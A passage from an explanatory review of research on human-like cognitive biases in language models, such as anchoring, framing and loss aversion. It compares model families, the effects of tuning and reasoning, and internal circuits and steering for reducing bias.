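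The size of the effect doesn't generalise, and the ranking of the families changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most affected grader, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely reacted to random numbers on factual questions. A 70B Llama model had the largest fall in negotiation, but a later Llama model was almost unaffected as a grader. More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that numerical hints consistently influenced the stronger GPT models of the time. A single score for how easily a family is anchored would therefore be misleading.

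Confidence is the best supported of the conditions that affect anchoring. Models from several developers keep their answers when they are sure of them and move toward the supplied number when they aren't, though Owusu and Feldman's direct evidence covers only small Llama and Qwen models. Corrections transfer less well between models. Jhang also asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120B's from 0.039 to 0.197, so testing the method only on Qwen would not have shown that it can increase anchoring in another model.

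### Does it predict self-anchoring?

No published study appears to have measured anchoring on outside numbers and self-anchoring in the same model under comparable conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both Yang's experiment and Harshavardhan's three-model test. Claude followed the stated error count and lost confidence in its own answers, while Gemini did neither. That would fit a general sensitivity to earlier text, but two models are too few to establish a correlation, and neither experiment measures anchoring cleanly.

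There is some reason to expect a link between self-anchoring and anchoring on outside numbers. In Harshavardhan's test, confidence drifted mainly on open-ended questions, where Claude, at least, was less sure. Outside numbers also influence a model most when it is unsure.

There is also reason to doubt this, because in Kumaran and colleagues' imperfect test, an earlier answer no longer anchored Gemma 3 12B when it was credited to another model. Seeing an answer may therefore not be enough by itself to cause self-anchoring. In addition, an outside number changes the estimate, while self-anchoring changes the model's confidence in it, and a model could repeat its earlier estimate exactly while becoming less sure of it.

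A direct test would use questions on which the models are unsure and show each model the same number twice, once as its own earlier estimate and once as the result of a slot machine. At each step, the model would give an estimate and its confidence. Measuring how the two effects correlate across models would take many models, since a test with 20 would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more.

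## Tests of many biases in many models

Anchoring on outside numbers runs in the same direction in most model families, but it is only one bias. Two large surveys tested models from many developers on a range of biases, and both conclude that human-like biases are common in all of them. A smaller study from October 2026 reused questions from the first survey and reports that most of the biases it tested run in the opposite direction from people's. That reversal may be a sign error, so it is weak evidence that newer models no longer make human-like errors.

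### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models from eight developers. They chose 30 biases from a chart of 188 human biases, mostly the ones mentioned most often in management publications. For each bias they wrote two question templates, a control and a treatment, which differ in the feature meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then invented 200 business scenarios and filled the gaps in the templates. Each scenario had five versions, giving 1,000 tests of each bias. A manual check of 300 tests found flaws in three.

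In one anchoring test, a marketing manager must decide how much of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model chooses a level between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10. In the treatment version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

The score compares the number of the option chosen in the control, *a₁*, with the number chosen in the treatment, *a₂*. In its simplest form it is

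$$m=\frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

where *k* is +1 or −1, depending on the order of the options, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a model rates a service 5 out of 7 on learning that 80% of customers are satisfied, and 3 out of 7 on learning that 20% are dissatisfied. This is the framing effect, in which equivalent descriptions produce different judgments. People also give the lower rating to the negative wording, so *k* is +1 and the score is 2/5, or 0.40. A fall from 3 to 1 would score 0.67, although it is also two steps, so small differences between models mean little.

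Most of the 30 average scores were positive. The two clear exceptions were status quo bias, where models preferred change over the existing arrangement, and the disposition effect. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, but the models preferred to sell the ones that had fallen.

The next table shows four of the biases in ten of the models. Loss aversion is giving losses more weight than equal gains, and the bandwagon effect is siding with the majority.

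| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Loss aversion | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
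| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Of the four biases, framing varies least between models. On the other three, two models from one developer can differ about as much as models from different developers. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the majority strongly and showed almost no loss aversion, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did nearly the opposite. When Malberg and colleagues grouped the models by their overall pattern of scores, some were grouped with their own family and others with models of similar size from other developers.

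Malberg and colleagues also rank the models by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign. On this measure the models score within a narrow range, 0.32 to 0.41, and the Gemini models are among the least biased. But a program that picked answers at random scored 0.54, higher than any model, although its signed scores averaged zero. The unsigned measure counts inconsistency as bias, so the ranking is a poor guide to which family reasons most like people.

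### Eight biases and 2.8 million answers

The second survey covers fewer biases in more models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates written with psychologists. A program filled the blanks in each template 25 times with random words and numbers, and the researchers wrote every scenario at five levels of detail. Twenty models answered all 27,500 prompts at four temperatures, and the other 25 answered them at one. This produced 2,887,500 answers, but each bias was tested with only 20 to 40 templates.

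In one example, the models read that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then have to say how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, since the state has more than 20 million residents. The models replied in their own words, and a program worked out which option each reply favoured by matching its wording to the options and looking for positive or negative words nearby. Knipper and colleagues report the share of answers that showed the bias.

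Averaged over the eight biases, that share ran from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. For single biases the range was wider, from 0% (Gemma 2 27B on confirmation bias) to 87% (Qwen2.5-1.5B on framing).

Most of the variation in the share of biased answers was within families. The share ranged from 17.8% to 26.7% among the best models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, but from 20.0% to 57.3% among Alibaba's models alone. Larger models from different developers still had different weaknesses.

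| Bias | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 21% | 21% | 19% | 35% | 24% |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| Confirmation | 1% | 14% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Framing | 19% | 26% | 32% | 30% | 44% |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad into an ambiguous event) | 15% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 36% |
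| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 11% | 46% | 35% | 16% | 33% |
| Prospect theory (avoiding losses too strongly) | 25% | 26% | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | 47% | 45% | 59% | 49% | 60% |
| All eight | 18% | 26% | 27% | 26% | 31% |

All five models did well on availability. Four did worst on stereotypes, but Claude did marginally worse on overattribution than on stereotypes. The models differed most on overattribution, where Claude gave more than four times as many biased answers as GPT-4.1.

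These percentages isolate bias less well than the first survey's scores because the questions have no control version. A model without information about Florida's population may give a low number whether or not the prompt mentions traffic. An irrelevant answer, however, counts as unbiased. The two surveys' results therefore differ for Llama 3.2 1B, which had the lowest average signed score of the 20 models in the first and the second-highest share of biased answers among the 45 in the second. In the first survey, it also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. It is probably just unreliable, and the first survey's comparison of control with treatment cancels errors unrelated to the trigger.

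### Size and detail

The second survey's claim about model size needs the same caution. Its abstract reports that larger models "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", and its conclusion says that they reduce susceptibility by up to 39.5%. Neither describes the calculation, which gives a gap of 39.5 points between the best and worst of the 45 models. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models came from different developers and the best one is a reasoning model whose size OpenAI has not published.

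Comparing models within the Qwen2.5 family is cleaner. The share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Greater competence presumably explains part of this decline. Anchoring fell less, from 44% in the smallest model to 24% in the largest. In Gemma 3, the 1B model anchored slightly less often than the 12B model. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and either size or general ability.

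Longer prompts reduced bias a little, with the average share of biased answers falling from 39.0% at the lowest level of detail to 34.5% at the two highest. Prompts at the middle levels list the steps of the task and describe a good answer, using words such as "objective" and "fair". Availability bias fell most, from 27.8% to 12.9%, while anchoring hardly changed.

Extra detail made overattribution worse. The abstract gives the deterioration as up to 8.8%, but in the survey's results the share of biased answers rose 14.4 points, from 33.3% at the first level of detail to 47.7% at the third. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added context drew attention to the part of the story that encouraged the mistake.

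### A test that reports the direction

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University, used 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Kraishan fixed the selection before collecting any answers. One of the biases was escalation of commitment, which is sticking to a failing course because one chose it.

The study tested six models from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and a thinking and an ordinary version of Qwen3. It lists seven because it counts Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a thinking phase as two models. Each model answered every version of each question ten times at every thinking setting, for 12,350 calls in all. Newer models have since replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

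Kraishan averages the ten answers in each condition and calculates a signed bias score:

$$s=k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average option numbers in the treatment and control, *n* is the number of options, and *k* is again +1 or −1. Suppose a model's average choice is option 6.0 (50% of the budget) in the control and option 7.6 after a question that mentions 87%. With 11 options and a *k* of +1, the score is 1.6/10, or +0.16. If the average had dropped to 5.0 instead, the score would be −0.10.

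The table compares the average scores in the two studies. The *p*-values use Holm's correction for the six biases and treat the five questions, not the calls, as the observations.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, seven models | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
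| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models, from +0.11 in the thinking version of Qwen3 to +0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. The average was +0.163, or about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven, but results for the last three varied too much between questions to be reliable. Availability was close to zero. Kraishan concludes that auditors who check these models only for human biases are using the wrong checklist.

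### Why the same questions might give opposite results

One-sided scoring can hide a reversed effect, which is a good explanation for part of the disagreement with Knipper and colleagues. In one of their framing questions, a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate is a better choice than one with an 83% success rate, and an answer counts as biased only if it picks the second surgeon. A model biased toward options described by death rates would therefore look unbiased. Kraishan points out that models could show no framing bias in that survey and still show a reversed effect on a signed test.

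This can't explain the disagreement with Malberg and colleagues, whose score also has a sign. Their survey detected two strong reversals, in status quo bias and the disposition effect, but found framing and loss aversion in the human direction. Kraishan suggests three other reasons for the difference and tests none of them directly:

- **Sampling.** Malberg and colleagues took one answer per question at a temperature of zero, while Kraishan averaged ten at a temperature of 1. Averaging removes noise, but it is hard to see why it would turn a strong positive effect into a strong negative one.
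- **Choice of questions.** Five questions per bias are a small draw from 1,000. For framing, the statistical test across questions makes an unlucky draw unlikely. For loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, it remains a real possibility. Kraishan argues that chance wouldn't give all seven models the same sign, but they all answered the same five questions, so one odd question could have pushed them all the same way.
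- **Newer models.** Kraishan's models date from 2025 or later, and training on human preferences may have pushed them past neutrality. The way to find out is to give the same 30 questions to a model from the first survey, such as Llama 3.1 70B. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studies many of the same biases and how later training changes them.

Another possible explanation, which Kraishan doesn't discuss, is that the signs are wrong. The benchmark subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's formula does the reverse. To compensate, the sign of the multiplier *k* would have to be reversed too, but Kraishan describes applying the benchmark's *k* "as specified". For the model whose rating fell from 5 to 3 when the wording became negative, the benchmark scores this human-like shift as +0.40, while Kraishan's formula with the same *k* gives (3 −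 5)/6, or −0.33.

The results fit this explanation well. Of the five effects that are negative in Kraishan's study, framing and loss aversion are the two largest both there and in the benchmark. Confirmation bias comes third in both, and the other two are small in both. Taken at face value, Kraishan's figure for framing would also mean that models rate a thing roughly two points higher out of seven when its description stresses its failures, which would be very strange behaviour to find in every family.

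The anchoring score could have kept the right sign because the benchmark's full formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference value, probably the anchor. Kraishan's formula gives a positive score when the answer rises, which is correct for a high anchor such as 87%.

This is an inference from the two published formulas. Kraishan has released the code and the scored answers, so it would be easy to check whether the models rated the negatively worded versions lower. If they did, framing affects newer models in the same direction as people, too. Either way, framing shifted answers in the same direction in every model Kraishan tested, and so did three of the other biases.

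The loss aversion scores have a further problem because they measure a consistent preference, whereas the framing scores measure a change of answer over something irrelevant. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, and the control and treatment differ only in the order of the two options. A model that firmly prefers one option in both versions therefore moves from one end of the scale to the other and scores close to +1 or −1.

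Nor is a preference for the sure gain always a bias. In Malberg and colleagues' design, the sure gain is an amount *a*, and the gamble has an equal chance of winning λ*a* or losing *a*. The expected value of the gamble is

$$\tfrac12\lambda a-\tfrac12 a=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,a}{2}$$

The paper requires λ to be above 2 and describes the gamble as more profitable on average than the sure gain, but that is true only if λ is above 3. With a sure gain of $100 and a λ of 2.5, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so a purely rational model would take the sure gain. Kraishan suggests that the models may have learned to maximise expected value. If λ was above 3 in some of the five questions and below 3 in others, such a model would gamble only when it was above 3, which could be why the results differed so much between questions.

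### Thinking for longer

Kraishan mainly asked whether reasoning models are less biased. Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive judgment that careful thought can correct, so more thinking might reduce them. The analysis uses the absolute value of each score, so a sign error would not affect it.

The experimenter limited the number of thinking tokens each reasoning model could use and recorded how many it used. All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to different providers. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens per call.

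| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the thinking limit, usually well below it. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converted the limit into an effort level, and the three positive limits all produced about the same amount of thinking. The providers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't enforce the limit. Both models thought at length even with a limit of zero, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. A researcher who recorded only the requested limits would have missed these large differences between the four models.

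Kraishan therefore excluded the zero-limit answers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and compared those two models with DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary version of Qwen3. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could each be compared with the same model with thinking switched off.

| Family | Extra bias in the reasoning model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about +0.03 | −0.024 to +0.088 |
| DeepSeek | +0.026 | −0.013 to +0.070 |
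| GPT | +0.056 | −0.014 to +0.140 |
| Qwen | +0.015 | −0.046 to +0.079 |
| All four | +0.031 | −0.010 to +0.074 |

No family's reasoning model was less biased than its comparator, and none was reliably more biased. The most favourable end of the combined interval is a reduction of only 0.01, compared with a score of about 0.25 for the ordinary models, so a large reduction in bias on this mix of questions is unlikely. However, loss aversion makes up roughly a third of the average score, and on that measure a reasoning model that held the same preference more firmly would look more biased.

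Within each model, more thinking didn't reliably reduce the size of the scores. Claude is the best test because its thinking ranged from none to several hundred tokens, and its average score hardly changed. The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 did become slightly more negative with more thinking. Kraishan describes this as a drift away from human behaviour, but if the signs are wrong, the two models became slightly more like humans.

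Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning helped more, mainly on framing. Their survey includes reasoning models and ordinary models of the same size and lineage. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the table below are the distilled Qwen and Llama versions. Each cell gives the share of biased answers, first for the reasoning model, then for the ordinary model.

| Reasoning model and comparator | Framing | Anchoring | All eight biases |
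|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5 32B | 18%, 40% | 22%, 28% | 20%, 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B, Qwen2.5 32B | 14%, 40% | 27%, 28% | 22%, 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B, Qwen2.5 14B | 17%, 64% | 31%, 30% | 29%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 28%, 30% | 38%, 35% | 26%, 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 30%, 59% | 45%, 46% | 37%, 39% |

Reasoning models gave fewer biased answers about framing in all five pairs, though only slightly fewer for the larger Llama. Only QwQ did noticeably better on anchoring. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 32B on all eight biases, so Knipper and colleagues understate its advantage when they report no comparable gains outside framing. It also lost less than Qwen2.5 in Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations, where, without a warning, OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o.

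The two studies' framing questions require different things. To choose between the surgeons, a model only has to work out that 11% mortality means 89% success, and written reasoning helps greatly with such arithmetic. In Malberg and colleagues' framing test, which Kraishan reused, the model gets one description to rate, with no second description to compare and no correct answer to calculate. Reasoning may therefore help when a model can detect the bias by checking a fact or a sum, but do little when the question requires a judgment.

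Anchoring on a budget involves a judgment of that kind, and a small change to the prompt reduced it slightly more than extra thinking did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, the average anchoring score fell by 0.015, or about a tenth. It fell on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but with so few questions the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = .057).

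## Where differences between families come from

Two developers' models could differ because of pretraining, post-training, or chance, since two training runs on the same data don't produce identical models. Separating these causes requires retraining models, which researchers have done with small open ones. In those experiments, the pretrained base influenced the overall pattern of biases more than the instruction data did, although tuning often made individual biases much stronger. Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

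### Stronger biases after tuning

Early studies disagreed about how post-training affects cognitive biases. Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that human-like biases had faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and mostly found more bias in the tuned versions.

They tested three biases. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average, such as taking $3,000 instead of an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior third option makes one of the original two more attractive. The score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent, so a rise from 70% to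 90% scores 0.20.

| Bias | GPT-3, base → text-davinci-003 | T5, base → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B, base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
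| Decoy effect, cheap target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

A base model can score near zero on a bias test without reasoning well, because a model that ignores the content of a question also ignores the part meant to bias it. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

Mistral's base model seems to have had the certainty effect before any tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues showed it a few unrelated choices before the test, such as a white shirt or a black one, so that it could learn the format, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so tuning probably does more than teach a model to answer questions. The GPT-3 comparison is the weakest of the three, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed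 between the versions.

### Exchanging the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, by three of the same researchers, separates the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data by swapping the data between OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The tuned versions of these models had opposite biases on some tests. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format.

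The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers tuned each base model on its usual data three times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, so differences between the three runs are due to chance.
2. They tuned each base model on the other's data, again with three seeds. This gave 12 models, three for each combination of base and data.
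3. They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.
4. They grouped the models by base and then by instruction data, and measured which grouping put models with similar scores together.

If the instruction data determine the biases, an OLMo model and a T5 model tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If the base model determines them, OLMo models should have similar biases even when tuned on different data.

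One measure of a grouping's quality is the silhouette score, which is calculated for each model and then averaged:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here *a* is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap completely.

Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups by their answers to individual scenarios, without information about their training, its groups matched the two base models with two exceptions.

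The base model matters more than the instruction data, but the groups still overlap a great deal. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was 4%.

Individual biases also follow different patterns. The next table gives the average score over three seeds for four of them.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
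|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the base model, and all six OLMo models scored higher than all six T5 models. Loss aversion seems to depend on the instruction data, since all six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan. With 32 biases examined, there is about a 7% chance that at least one would separate the models this completely by instruction data through luck alone.

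### How much chance can change

Changing only the random seed sometimes reversed a bias. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias. The three T5 models tuned on Flan scored +0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, which is valuing something more because one owns it.

The paper calls this variation moderate, which is fair on a scale from −1 to 1, but most of the scores are small too. For models tuned on their usual data, the standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10 in OLMo, where the average absolute score is 0.11, and about 0.13 in T5, where it is 0.09. Anyone who trained each model only once could easily report the wrong direction for a given bias. Comparisons of released models have the same weakness, because each comes from a single training run.

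The researchers found that six Llama 2 and Mistral models tuned by other teams also grouped by base model. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random division would match the bases one time in ten.

The differences attributed to pretraining could also come from size or architecture, since OLMo and T5 differ in both. The tuning was also much lighter than a commercial developer's. It adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, and did not include learning from human preferences. Heavier post-training might override more of what a model learned in pretraining.

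### Learning to say no

Responses to moral dilemmas provide evidence that chat training can introduce a bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased.

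404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which someone hates a job that helps a lot of people, and the question is either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

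Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Tuning alone therefore doesn't produce the biases, so the content of the training must matter. The researchers suggest that the biases come from training models to behave as companies and users think a chatbot should.

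This is compatible with the data-exchange experiment, because chat training can strengthen a bias in every model that goes through it while the base model still accounts for more of the differences between tuned models. The Llama comparison covers only one family, though, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the same biases in Claude or GPT. Some biases may arise without post-training. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* presents preliminary evidence that base models can favour options whose rewards were high relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher absolute rewards.

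The preference for "no" was common in older models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, as people often do in surveys, and found that they favoured "no" instead. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" rather than neutral A and B labels, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

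Newer models are no longer all biased in the same direction. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas, asking both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. The bias scale runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no" to both questions, to +1, for one that always answers "yes."

A preference for "no" may come from the word itself or from its place after "yes" in the list of options, so Huang also tested the reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the published components imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. A separate test with neutral labels measured whether the model tended to give an approving verdict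 regardless of wording and order.

| Model, without reasoning | Score with "yes" first | Pull of the word | Pull of position | Pull towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the strongest pull towards approval of any model tested, though an ordinary test for yes-no bias would not detect it. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar hidden pull, of +0.26 to +0.32. It also had the largest pull towards the word "yes", whereas Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "no", so the Claude family has no fixed preference for "no". Anthropic may have changed the base model, the post-training or both between those versions, and the results can't distinguish these possibilities.

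With thinking on, Sonnet 4.5's score was 0.70 closer to zero than with it off. If two models are tested at different reasoning settings, a difference between their scores could therefore come from the settings rather than the model families.

### Where anchoring happens inside Qwen and Llama

Post-training could create new internal mechanisms for a bias or adjust those the base model already has. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined this question for anchoring in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 100 numerical questions, each with nine answer options and preceded by a sentence about a number from a slot machine. In the control version, a string of X's replaced the number.

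The experimenters measured *m*, the model's output score for the right answer minus its score for the anchor. A fall in *m* means that the anchor's score has risen relative to the right answer's. They then looked for the circuit, or set of connections between a model's components, that carries the effect.

They ran each question with and without the anchor and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in *m*. This estimate combines how much the signal in the connection changed with how sensitive *m* is to that signal. To test a circuit *C* made of the highest-ranked connections, they kept its signals as they were without the anchor and replaced all the others with signals from the anchored run. The share of the effect that the circuit accounts for is

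$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m_{\text{anchor}}}{m_{\text{control}}-m_{\text{anchor}}}$$

If *m* is 4 without the anchor, 2 with it and 3.6 when the experimenters preserve the circuit, the circuit accounts for (3.6 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 80%, of the effect. On average across circuits of different sizes, the best method recovered 92% to 97% of the effect, while random sets of connections recovered 25% to 33%.

The circuits lay mainly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, but were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and dropped off sharply after the middle. Instruction tuning did not change these broad locations, and low and high anchors had almost identical depth profiles within each model. Two families can therefore both move towards an anchor while processing it in different layers.

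Tuning changed some of the details. When Owusu and colleagues took the top 5% of connections from a base model and from its tuned version, about 65% of them were the same, compared with the 5% expected for random selections. But a small circuit from one version didn't always work in the other. For low anchors, the Qwen base model's own circuit recovered 92% of the effect, while a circuit of the same size from the tuned version recovered only 29%.

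Results for circuits this small are erratic, so that drop may exaggerate the change. In the tuned Llama model, the circuit found with low anchors recovered 41% of the low-anchor effect, while the circuit found with high anchors recovered 81%. Circuits from the other version recovered at least 90% when averaged over all sizes. On balance, tuning seems to have mostly adjusted pathways that already existed in the base model, which fits the data-exchange result. However, the study covers two small models and their tuned versions, and it doesn't show that a circuit's depth affects how strongly a model anchors.

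### Turning a bias down

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's overall pattern of internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If a flat boundary separates the points for biased cases from those for unbiased ones, the direction across it is associated with the bias. Researchers can then use steering, which shifts the activity along that direction while the model replies, to test whether the direction affects the answer.

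Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried this on four groups of biases after measuring them in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models were almost identical on opinion questions, where all three chose the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. They differed much more when comparing two items. The order of presentation determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

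To find the directions, the experimenters added guidance to each question that either encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. For judgment biases, one version said that earlier examples often reliably indicate future performance, and the other said that they do not. Simple classifiers could identify which guidance was present from the model's internal activity, with 97.8% accuracy on average.

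That accuracy is weak evidence of a direction for bias. The two versions have the same structure, but one endorses the shortcut and the other rejects it, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the word "not". Steering is a better test because it changes behaviour, and it reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. It caused almost no loss of general ability in Llama, but a loss of up to 19 percentage points in Qwen when it targeted judgment biases.

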